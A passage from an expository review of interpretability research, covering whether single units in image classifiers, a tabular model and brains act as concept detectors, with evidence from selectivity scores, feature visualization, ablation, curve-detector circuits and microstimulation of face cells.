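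There may still be more than one good set of axes. Brown and colleagues paired the units of separately trained networks as well as possible and measured how closely their activities matched. The match was far from perfect and hardly improved in wider networks. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower than the match between two untrained networks.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, reached a more positive conclusion by comparing the match between two networks with a different baseline, the match after one of them is rotated. For networks of equal size, their score is the average correlation between units after the best one-to-one pairing. For networks of different sizes, a unit can divide its weight among several partners, but every unit's total weight must be used. If every unit could take its best partner, a very wide network would seem to match everything.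 The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, whether the networks differed in their random starting weights, their design or their training images. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would have made no difference.

The two results are compatible. Units in separately trained networks resemble each other more than random directions would, but much less than if training always led to the same units. Khosla and Williams note that most units have no recognisable meaning but matter for performance. A unit can therefore recur across networks without detecting any concept that people have a name for.

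Matching axes may also help performance. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues trained 180 networks to classify images while either matching or avoiding the axes of a reference network. The networks that matched were more accurate, whichever layer they matched, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. But the matching score also rewards similarity between the layers as a whole, so these networks may have benefited from copying a working solution rather than from matching its axes. A fairer comparison would use networks that copied a rotated version of the reference layer.

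### A theory of shared axes

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved in *Contravariance Theory* that networks must share their axes under certain conditions. The ReLU function bends sharply at zero, so if a unit's input crosses zero for some images and the next layer uses the unit, the next layer's activity bends at the same point. A linear map cannot remove or move that bend. So if linear maps turn one network's activity into the other's both before and after the nonlinear step, every such unit in the first network must have a counterpart in the second that bends at the same point. Before the nonlinear step, the two units' activities are then the same except for their scale.

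The share of a layer's units that must match is at least *m*/*d*, where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number with which a network of that design could do the task equally well. If a layer has 256 units and the task requires at least 192, at least 75% must match. This minimum share is higher for harder tasks, which raise *m*, and lower for layers with spare units, which raise *d*. A second theorem covers networks with no redundant units. If two of these agree at the last layer, up to a linear map, their earlier layers must also match unit by unit, apart from rare exceptions.

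Yamins and Nayebi leave open how closely real networks and brains meet these conditions. The weak matches that Brown and colleagues found suggest that ordinary image networks fall short of them. The theorems also do not show whether the shared units correspond to human concepts.

In transformers, the design behind current language models, the theory predicts special axes for the units inside each block that pass through a nonlinear function. It does not predict them for the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. Yamins and Nayebi think a 2025 search for special axes in image transformers failed because it was done in the residual stream.

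### Axes in the brain

Researchers can compare the axes of different brains, although they can't rotate the neural activity of a living animal. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that axes are consistent between individuals, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. It also reports that these axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring than alternative axes.

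Khosla and Williams compared image networks with brain scans of four people who viewed 1,000 pictures. When they matched individual units, the networks resembled the brain's object-recognition pathway more than they resembled two other visual pathways. The usual linear comparison did not detect this difference. But each "unit" in the scans was a small block of tissue containing many neurons, so the result does not show that the axes of single neurons are special.

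There are theoretical reasons to expect that they sometimes are. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that biological constraints can shape the responses of single neurons so strongly that they reveal the method the brain uses. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) sets out conditions under which every optimal network must have the same single-neuron responses. Where those conditions fail, rotating the population's activity can scramble the responses of individual neurons without changing how similar the population's responses to any two stimuli are.

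All these comparisons set units against random or rotated directions, but researchers can also search for better directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used clustering to find directions in an early layer of an image network. The top images for these directions were more alike than those for single units, and the result largely held in three sets of brain recordings. A unit can therefore be a better detector than most random directions but a worse one than a direction found by searching.

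## Object detectors in image classifiers: one unit, conflicting scores

A unit can stand out from random directions in its layer and still be a poor detector. In image classifiers, how poor it looks depends heavily on which score is used. In 2014, one group reported that many units in one of these networks were object detectors. In 2020, another group examined more than 5,000 units in a network of the same design and concluded that none were object detectors.

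### The 60 strongest images

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network with AlexNet's design that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Its 2.4 million training images had scene labels but no object labels. Objects help distinguish scenes. When the researchers removed objects from bedroom pictures until the network could only just recognise them as bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases.

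To label a unit, the researchers took the images that excited it most and cut out the region of each that caused the response. Workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the 60 strongest cut-outs, named what they had in common and marked the ones that didn't fit. The unit's precision was the share that fitted. About 60% of the units in each layer passed the 75% precision cut-off. Not all of these were object detectors, because the common theme could be anything from "blue" or "vertical lines" to cars or kitchens. In the last convolutional layer, they counted 115 of the 256 units as not detecting objects, which leaves 141 that did.

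This procedure favours high scores because the workers scored each label on the same pictures they had used to choose it. As a separate check, the researchers compared the units' active regions with the outlines of objects in 8,220 annotated scenes and reported that many units did very well.

Bau and colleagues replaced the workers' free choice of label with a fixed list of 1,197 concepts. Network Dissection treats a channel as active only where its activity is in the top 0.5% of its values over all positions in all images. The channel gets the label with the highest intersection over union, if that score exceeds 0.04.

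Suppose lamps cover 0.5% of the pixels and the channel's active region covers an equal area. At an intersection over union of 0.04, only 7.7% of the active region lies on lamps, and the same percentage of the lamps' area is active. Chance would give 0.5%, so the channel's activity is associated with lamps, but more than nine tenths of its strongest activity is elsewhere.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels, but only for channels where raters had agreed with an earlier human description. In the last convolutional layer of a scene network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the list of possible labels had too few colours and textures.

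### The Monarch butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues tested AlexNet on the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly. They approximated the 2014 test by taking the 60 pictures that activated each unit most strongly and finding the most common ImageNet class among them. For unit 1199 in fc6, the first layer after the convolutional ones, 59 of the 60 pictures showed Monarch butterflies. This precision of 0.98 makes the unit a Monarch detector by the 2014 criterion. Its CCMAS was 0.92.

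However, those 59 are fewer than 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set. The rest are spread over the unit's whole range of activity, and 72 of them produce no activity.

A lower threshold catches more Monarchs but also many other pictures. The unit's informedness peaks at 0.82, and Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above that threshold are not Monarchs. They call this share a false-alarm rate, but it is one minus the precision. The false-alarm rate in the usual sense can be at most about 12%, because the 72 silent Monarchs limit the hit rate to 94% and informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. (By the same counts, at most 98.7% of the images above the threshold can be non-Monarchs, slightly less than the paper reports.)

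| Threshold | Monarchs above it | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 60 strongest images | 59 of 1,241 | 5% | about 1 in 720,000 | 98% |
| Highest informedness | at most 1,169 of 1,241 | at most 94% | at most 12% | about 1% |

The unit is more selective for Monarchs than the 99% figure suggests, because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. Even the lowest precision that the counts allow, 1.3%, is nearly eight times that base rate. If a unit responded to 90% of Monarchs and only 1% of other pictures, 87% of the images above its threshold would still not be Monarchs. Informedness ignores the base rate, so the threshold at which it peaks is a poor one for judging precision when the class is rare.

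The top row of the table shows that a stricter threshold does not make the unit a detector of all Monarchs. The best hidden unit that Gale and colleagues tested, another Monarch unit in the next layer, had a hit rate of only 8% at perfect precision.

Unit 1199's CCMAS is high largely because about 83% of all images produce no activity in it. Monarch images produce an average activity of 39, so a CCMAS of 0.92 implies an average of only about 1.6 for all other images. A high CCMAS can be a poor guide to which images activate a unit most strongly. One unit had a CCMAS of 0.93 for a class that supplied only 1 of its 100 strongest images. Another scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its strongest images was orangutans. Across units, precision had a correlation of only 0.38 with CCMAS and only 0.15 with the highest informedness.

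### Regions, parts and whole-image classes

These results may not contradict the 2014 claims, which were not about ImageNet classes. The workers judged cut-out regions and could name a part, a colour or a texture. The researchers also reported that several units often responded to the same object, each to one appearance of it. Six units responded to lamps, each to a different type, and nine responded to people at different sizes or doing different things. A unit for one type of lamp should not respond to most lamps. Similarly, unit 1199 may respond to a wing pattern that is clearly visible in only some pictures of Monarchs.

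This defence requires a narrower label. If a unit responds to only one type of lamp, "lamp" is the wrong name for what it detects, and a reader who takes the name literally will expect a higher hit rate than the unit has.

The methods therefore test different claims. The 60 strongest cut-outs show whether the regions that excite a unit most share a theme. Pixel overlap shows whether a channel's strongest activity falls on a concept more often than chance. Hit rates and false-alarm rates over ImageNet classes show whether a unit can tell pictures of a class from all other pictures, which is what "object detector" suggests to most people.

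Gale and colleagues also retested 49 channels that Zhou and colleagues had listed as bus detectors in the longer account of Network Dissection. The channels came from VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, two image classifiers newer than AlexNet. Of the 100,000 test pictures, 300 were of buses. In one GoogLeNet, the channel with the highest pixel overlap for buses had no buses among the 100 pictures that activated it most, although its average activity was about three times as high for buses as for other pictures. The best of the 49 channels had 58 buses in its top 100, which is below the 75% cut-off but almost 200 times the number expected by chance.

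Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct responses. ImageNet gives each picture one label, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" can contain an unlabelled bus. The pixel labels in Network Dissection avoid this problem, but they don't show how a channel ranks whole pictures.

Gale and colleagues suggest a reasonable minimum standard for a detector. At some threshold, it should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. For Monarchs, a unit would have to respond to at least 621 of the 1,241 Monarch pictures and to a smaller number of the 720,000 other pictures. Their scores do not test this standard directly. The hit rates at 95% and 100% precision use stricter thresholds, and the threshold of highest informedness is far too lenient, so a unit could in principle meet the standard at a threshold in between.

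### Images made to excite a unit

Activation maximisation seems to avoid the need to choose test pictures. If the image generated for a unit looks like a lighthouse, the unit presumably detects lighthouses. To test how often such images are recognisable, Gale and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and showed each set to five or six people, who said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common.

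| Layer | People who saw a common object | Units for which at least 80% of people saw one | Of those units, share where people's answer matched the class of the strongest photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last convolutional layer | 22% | 4.3% | 34% |
| fc6 | 21% | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output layer | 71% | 59.3% | 95% |

Output units are a useful control because training assigns each of them a class. People recognised the images for most output units, so the method can work. It rarely worked for hidden units, and even when people agreed on what the images showed, their answer often failed to predict which photographs activated the unit. Everyone saw dogs in the images for one convolutional unit, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor". The instructions told people to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape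 or texture, so the low percentages are evidence against object detectors but not against units that detect simpler features.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that images generated to excite a unit show something unrelated to the unit's normal behaviour, while the network classifies photographs almost exactly as before. Because few networks will have been tampered with, the team also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. They generated an image for each output class and compared the activity it caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs. A score of 1 means that the generated image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to one another, and 0 means that it is no more similar than photographs of other classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the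 first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A generated image of a cat can therefore excite the cat unit while causing largely different activity in earlier layers from a photograph of a cat.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any method of this kind can guarantee. Suppose you know which images give a unit its highest and lowest activity, and what those two values are. If you guess the midpoint for every other image, you will never be wrong by more than half the range. Without further knowledge of the network, no other use of those two images can guarantee a smaller error. For example, two units might respond most strongly to the same picture of a Monarch butterfly, but one might be inactive for everything except Monarchs while the other is nearly as active for every insect. Activation maximisation would give the same image for both, though their precision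 would be very different. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show how well the images work for typical units.

### How well people can predict a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed volunteers nine images that strongly excited a GoogLeNet channel and nine that excited it least, then asked them which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The volunteers were right 82% of the time when the example images were generated, and 92% when they were ordinary photographs found by searching a collection.

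The photographs in that test came from the extremes of the channel's range, which made the choice easy. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two versions of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asked participants which version would excite the unit more. If people understand which feature drives a unit, they should know which patch matters. Participants were right 68% of the time when given generated images as references, 66–67% with other kinds of reference images, and 60% with none. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible gave 63%.

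Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the two-photograph test to 767 units in nine networks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activity instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with generated images as references it was close to chance.

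This drop suggests that a unit's strongest images are a poor guide to its more ordinary responses, just as unit 1199's 60 strongest pictures are a poor guide to its other responses. But a perfect detector of a rare class would also score poorly on the harder test. The top 1% of the pictures in the AlexNet study is about 7,200 images, nearly six times the number of Monarchs. The pictures around a perfect Monarch unit's 99th percentile would therefore include no Monarchs, and knowing that the unit detects Monarchs would not help anyone rank them.

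Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) questioned the two-photograph test itself in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly exciting reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what excites it. Guessing would give 50%, but people scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, because they could still see what the unit does not respond to and rule out one of the two photographs. Measuring scores from these baselines reversed the ranking of the two networks. The baseline was higher still in a pilot for *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), where people doing a version of the task with covered patches were right 83% of the time without seeing any reference images.

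Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that people cannot solve by elimination. In one, people click where they think a feature is active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people for six vision transformers, which are image networks built on the design of language models. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled pictures and between 71 and 80 for four more general models of similar size. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score, so a feature may seem clearer to people than it is.

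These were features of sparse autoencoders, not single neurons, so the scores do not apply to units like the Monarch one. The clicking task also tests only where a feature is active in a picture, not whether it is active there at all, so a feature could score well and still miss most examples of its concept.

### Diagnostic codes in a tabular model

Knauer and Rodner searched for grandmother cells in TabPFN, the network that works on tables of data rather than images. They examined all 2,304 neurons while the network made four kinds of prediction about emergency patients. They computed the mutual information between each neuron and each diagnostic code, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and then ranked the neurons for each code by this measure. If a fraction *p* of all neurons are at least as strongly associated with a code as a given neuron, that neuron's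 "surprisal" for the code is −log *p*. Its selectivity for the code is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the codes.

The neuron with the highest selectivity, 0.73, was associated with the code for congenital malformations. Its surprisal was 6.13 (*p* = 0.0022), which placed it fifth among the 2,304 neurons in strength of association with that code. Its selectivity was so high because it ranked low for nearly every other code. Since the score uses ranks, even a neuron in first place might have only a weak association with its code.

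For each prediction task, Knauer and Rodner picked the neuron and code with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity. The result was statistically significant in two of the four tasks. The second significant neuron had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents.

In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) repeated the search a few months later on a newer version of TabPFN. They used the mutual information itself instead of ranks, and left out codes with fewer than 100 cases. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the codes among patients, keeping each patient's set together. Fewer than 1% of neurons were both significantly associated with a code and selective for it.

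The best neurons in this second search were associated with codes such as depressive episodes, heart failure and obesity, but not with congenital malformations or transport accidents. This gives little reason to think that either of those two codes has a neuron of its own, although it is not a failed replication, because the network, the score and the list of codes had all changed. Selectivity still depended on the length of the list. A neuron equally associated with every code would have a selectivity of 4.2% on the list of 24 broad codes and 0.3% on the list of 354 detailed ones. The significant neurons accordingly fell into two clusters, with higher selectivity for the broad codes.

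## What happens when selective units are removed, stimulated or rebuilt

A unit's selective response doesn't show that the rest of the system uses that response, so researchers also change the unit's activity while keeping the picture the same. They remove a unit to test whether the system needs it, and force it on to test whether its activity is enough to produce an effect.

### Overall accuracy after ablation

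Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They held the activity of a unit, or of a whole channel in convolutional layers, at zero for every picture and measured how much the network's error on test pictures rose. They then compared this rise with the unit's class selectivity, as measured by the CCMAS formula.

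In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095, and removing many highly selective units had little effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels also did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them, or generating images to excite them, could be misleading.

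CCMAS can be high for a unit whose strongest responses are to other classes, so some of these "selective" units may have been poor detectors. But the results were similar with mutual information, which also counts information a unit carries about several classes, so the choice of score is unlikely to explain the results.

### Accuracy class by class

If a unit detects beds, removing it should reduce accuracy on bedrooms much more than on waterfalls. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured accuracy separately for each class. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered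 accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

Both results can be true because overall accuracy is the average over all 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. If removing one unit lowers accuracy by 20 points in each of two classes, and removing another lowers it by half a point in every class, overall accuracy falls by 0.11 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The second unit then seems more important, though only the first is crucial for any particular class. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their own network, where removing more selective units tended to cause less damage overall but more damage to the class that suffered most.

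Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates a unit's importance, since any disturbance will hit some class hardest. As a control, the researchers removed random directions from the layer instead of units. Removing a unit generally hurt the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points.

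Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the method to groups of units in VGG-16, another scene classifier. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the effects below on new ones.

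| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the 20 units chosen for their importance to ski resorts hardly affected accuracy on other classes, and those 20 units alone preserved most of the accuracy on ski resorts. These results are more informative than the drop in accuracy on ski resorts, which is expected given how the units were chosen. The same held on average across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on it to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

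The four units most important for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in many other scenes. Across the layer, units that mattered for many classes matched visual concepts better than units that mattered for one class or none. In this network, a unit that matches a recognisable concept typically contributes to several decisions, and the network uses several such units for each decision.

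### Switching units on and off in an image generator

Bau and colleagues also studied networks that produce pictures from lists of random numbers. A unit in such a network that is active where a tree will appear may help to draw the tree. It isn't detecting the tree, because the tree doesn't exist yet.

In a network that generates pictures of outdoor church scenes, researchers identified the 20 units whose activity overlapped most with trees and switched them off. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The pictures still looked realistic, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees would have hidden. These units help to produce trees, but nearly half of the tree area remained without them, so other units must also contribute.

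Forcing 20 door units on usually produced a door when the location was on a building, and worked especially well on existing windows. The door's size and style suited its surroundings. Forcing the same units on in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door. The units can cause a door to appear, but only where the rest of the network's activity allows one.

### Redundancy and unnatural activity

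A unit can matter even if removing it changes nothing. If two units carry the same signal and the next layer needs only one of them, removing either has no effect, but removing both destroys the signal. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can encourage networks to develop such copies. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network can become robust to dropout by copying information into just enough units to survive the usual losses. A small effect from removing one unit is therefore weak evidence that its signal is unimportant, and removing groups of units is a better test.

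Ablation can also overstate a unit's importance by putting the network into a state it never encountered in training. The damage may then come from the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the unit's information. Morcos and colleagues point out that fixing a unit at a value it hardly ever takes would probably hurt performance drastically. In the CIFAR-10 network, they found that fixing channels at their average activity did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero.

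One likely reason for this is that many units are usually inactive. If a unit's activity is 0 for nine pictures out of ten and 10 for the tenth, its average is 1, a value it never takes. Fixing it at 1 sends later layers a weak false signal on every picture, whereas fixing it at 0 changes its output for only one picture in ten. For a unit that is nearly always active, zero could be the less natural choice.

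Ablation is also hard to interpret when a unit represents more than one concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, that detects cars. The next layer spreads its signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Removing one of those neurons could make the network worse at recognising both dogs and cars, and a researcher could not tell from the drops in accuracy alone which of the two the neuron mainly detects.

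### Training networks to be more or less selective

Removing a unit from a finished network cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place, because all its other units learned to work alongside the one that is now missing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, controlled selectivity during training instead. A network normally learns by reducing a measure of its errors, called the loss. They changed what it had to reduce to

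loss = classification error − *α* × average class selectivity.

A negative *α* penalizes selectivity, so training reduces it, while a positive *α* makes training increase it. Selectivity is again measured as CCMAS, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. The researchers left out the output layer because its units have to be selective for classes. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

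Networks lost little or no accuracy when training removed most of their class selectivity. In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the extra training term that controls selectivity, and it fell when selectivity was lower still. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Even the weakest pressure to increase selectivity significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy, and the strongest reduced it to about 25%.

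The networks might have moved their selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, where the extra term would not measure it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the linear mixtures with the highest class selectivity. Even these became less selective as the extra term penalized selectivity more strongly, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective mixtures stayed about as selective as before. This makes sense because the output layer has to separate the classes using a weighted sum of its inputs.

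These experiments show what a network can learn to do without, but an ordinary network may still rely on it. The bed unit helps its own network recognise bedrooms even if another network could do so without one. The experiments also concern selectivity for whole classes. A unit for snow responds to ski resorts, glaciers and many other scenes, so it could have low class selectivity and still be an excellent detector.

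### The curve detectors

Ablation removes a unit to test what the network loses without it. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the most thorough study of a small group of units, also traced how their responses arise. It examined ten neurons in an early layer of GoogLeNet, each of which responds to curved lines and edges at a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues list seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves, each counting against a different alternative explanation.

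| Evidence | Result | What it counts against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images generated to excite a neuron | They showed curves, even when the method rewarded variety | The neuron responds to something that often accompanies curves, such as a clock |
| Natural images at all levels of activity | The strongest responses were to curves, and weaker ones often to imperfect curves | The generated images are misleading, or the neuron has a second common trigger |
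| Natural images, rotated gradually | As one neuron's response faded, the next one's grew | The neurons detect different things, not one shape at different angles |
| Drawn curves and angles | Colour hardly mattered, and angles became more effective as their corners became rounder | The neuron responds to colour, or to any shape with the right orientation |
| Weights into the neurons | Earlier curve detectors excite them at points along a curve, and detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit them | An unrelated mechanism is responsible for much of the activity |
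| Weights out of the neurons | They feed units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces | Later layers ignore the neurons |
| Replacements with weights set by hand | Their responses to drawn curves were similar | The explanation of the weights sounds plausible but would not work |

Cammarata sorted more than 800 natural images by hand into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves of the wrong orientation and no curve. He did this for one neuron, without seeing how strongly each image had activated it. The groups matched different levels of activity well. Some images he had marked as having no curve still excited the neuron, but a closer look at what had driven the response often revealed a faint curve he had missed.

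The neuron was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Most images labelled as curves seemed to produce a weak response or none. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors, which have a large effect when clear curves are so rare. They therefore did not publish a hit rate, and instead calculated that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total activity. So even for this neuron, there is good evidence that a strong response means a curve, but much less evidence that a curve in a photograph reliably produces a response.

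Drawn curves partly filled this gap, because the researchers could choose each curve's orientation and radius. The best curves raised a neuron's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average. But barely visible changes sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial replacement for a network's curve-detecting neurons and the earlier layers that feed them. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of the researchers set about 50,000 weights without looking at the original network. The weights combine simple edge detectors into line detectors, and those into detectors for small curves and then larger ones. The replacement detected curves but, unlike the original, did not cope well with varied colours and textures. Combining edges in this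 way is therefore enough to produce the neurons' main response, but not everything they do.

The seven tests don't show how much worse the network would classify pictures without its curve detectors, or that every orientation has its own neuron. The ten neurons leave gaps between orientations, which are partly filled by "double curve" neurons that each respond to two very different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer and found features for several of the missing orientations. The autoencoder also split one double-curve neuron mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. The double-curve feature shrank when Gorton increased the pressure towards sparse activity. So even in the network's best-understood family of units, some curve detectors are directions in the layer's activation space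 rather than single neurons.

### Stimulating and silencing face cells

Researchers can excite cells in a monkey's brain with a small electric current. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, trained two macaques to view a noisy picture for 54 milliseconds and then look at one of two targets to report whether it showed a face. Before each experiment, the researchers recorded from the cells near the electrode. They called a site face-selective if its average responses to faces and to other pictures differed by more than one standard deviation.

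Stimulation made the monkeys choose "face" significantly more often at 19 of 31 face-selective sites (61%), but at only one of 55 other sites. It never made them choose "not a face" significantly more often. If the current had just distracted the monkeys or pushed their eyes towards one target, it should have had similar effects at both kinds of site. The shift was larger at more selective sites, with a correlation of 0.64 when the current arrived 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture. When it arrived in the first 50 milliseconds, before the cells normally respond to a picture, the size of the shift was not related to selectivity.

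In the converse test, Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) suppressed small clusters of face neurons with light or a drug (*Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*). They found that face neurons play a causal role in telling male faces from female ones. Together, the two experiments show that the brain uses activity in these clusters to judge faces, which the recordings alone could not establish.

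Stimulation experiments don't show that face patches serve only faces. In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) found that stimulating the centre of a face patch strongly distorted monkeys' perception of faces. It had no effect on the perception of many other objects, but it did alter the perception of apples and cartoon houses. It even affected some objects that did not normally activate the patch. For those objects, the current must have created activity that would not otherwise have been there, so the effect is poor evidence that the patch normally helps the monkey see them.

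Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, tested whether stimulating body patches, whose cells prefer bodies, would affect only the sorting of bodies from objects. They concluded that the effects came from a complex interplay of factors, only one of which was the patch's preferred category.

All these experiments changed the activity of many cells at once. Even a weak current spreads through tissue and excites many neurons around the electrode. Afraz and colleagues could still interpret their result because face cells lie in clusters, so most of the cells they excited probably had similar preferences. The effects were indeed larger where neighbouring sites were also face-selective. The evidence from people is also coarse. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a 2015 review, lists cases in which stimulation made patients see complex forms, all of which used electrodes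 on the surface of the brain rather than fine wires inside it.

A comparable test of one human concept cell would be much harder, and the main experiments on these cells, from 2005 to 2026, recorded them without stimulating or silencing them. Neighbouring concept cells can respond to unrelated concepts. The wire that recorded the Jennifer Aniston cell also recorded one that responded to Kobe Bryant, and a current through it would probably excite both, along with many unidentified cells. Silencing the Aniston cell alone would require a way to reach a single neuron in a patient's brain. It might also have no visible effect, because if a typical picture activates millions of neurons in the medial temporal lobe, the patient could easily recognise Aniston without that cell.

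## Selective units in networks that were never trained

Removing a unit can show whether a finished network relies on it, but not where its selectivity came from. To find out, researchers run the same search on a network that has not been trained. Such a network already has its layers, connections and nonlinear functions, and only its weights are random. If the search finds the same kind of unit there, learning did not create the selectivity. (The control also works for sparse autoencoders, which researchers can train on a random network's activity.)

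An untrained network sometimes does as well as a trained one and sometimes clearly worse. The 2012 YouTube network, for example, had no good face neuron before training. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, compared AlexNet's units with a model of V4 neurons that prefer a certain curvature at a certain place on a shape's outline. In an untrained AlexNet, only 14% of units correlated above 0.5 with the model, and none reached the highest values found in the trained network or in monkeys.

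### Units tuned to the number of dots

People and many animals can estimate how many things they see without counting, and some neurons in monkeys fire most for a particular number of items. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for similar units in a network trained only to classify objects in photographs. They treated each position in a channel as a separate unit, which gave 37,632 units in the last layer they tested.

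Nasr and colleagues showed the network 336 images of dots, 21 for each of 16 numbers between 1 and 30. Area and density usually change with number, and some researchers think people judge number from these cues, as Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) note in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*. Nasr and colleagues therefore used three sets of images. In one, the dots were all about the same size. In another, the total dot area and the average spacing stayed the same whatever the number. In the last, the dots had various shapes, and the outline around the whole group stayed the same for numbers above four.

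A unit counted as number-selective if its responses differed significantly between numbers, at the 1% level, but not between the three sets. The effect of number also could not differ significantly between sets. By this test, 3,601 units (9.6%) were selective. Each responded most strongly, on average, to one preferred number, and its response fell gradually for smaller and larger numbers. The response curves were roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as they are for neurons in monkeys. More than half of these units preferred one or two dots.

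Nasr and colleagues then trained a small second network to judge, from the selective units' activity alone, whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time on new images, where guessing would give 50%. So the units carry information about number that extends to new images of the same kind. But the researchers added the second network to extract this information, so its success doesn't show that the original network uses it. A follow-up, *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, reports that removing units tuned to empty images impaired judgements of zero specifically.

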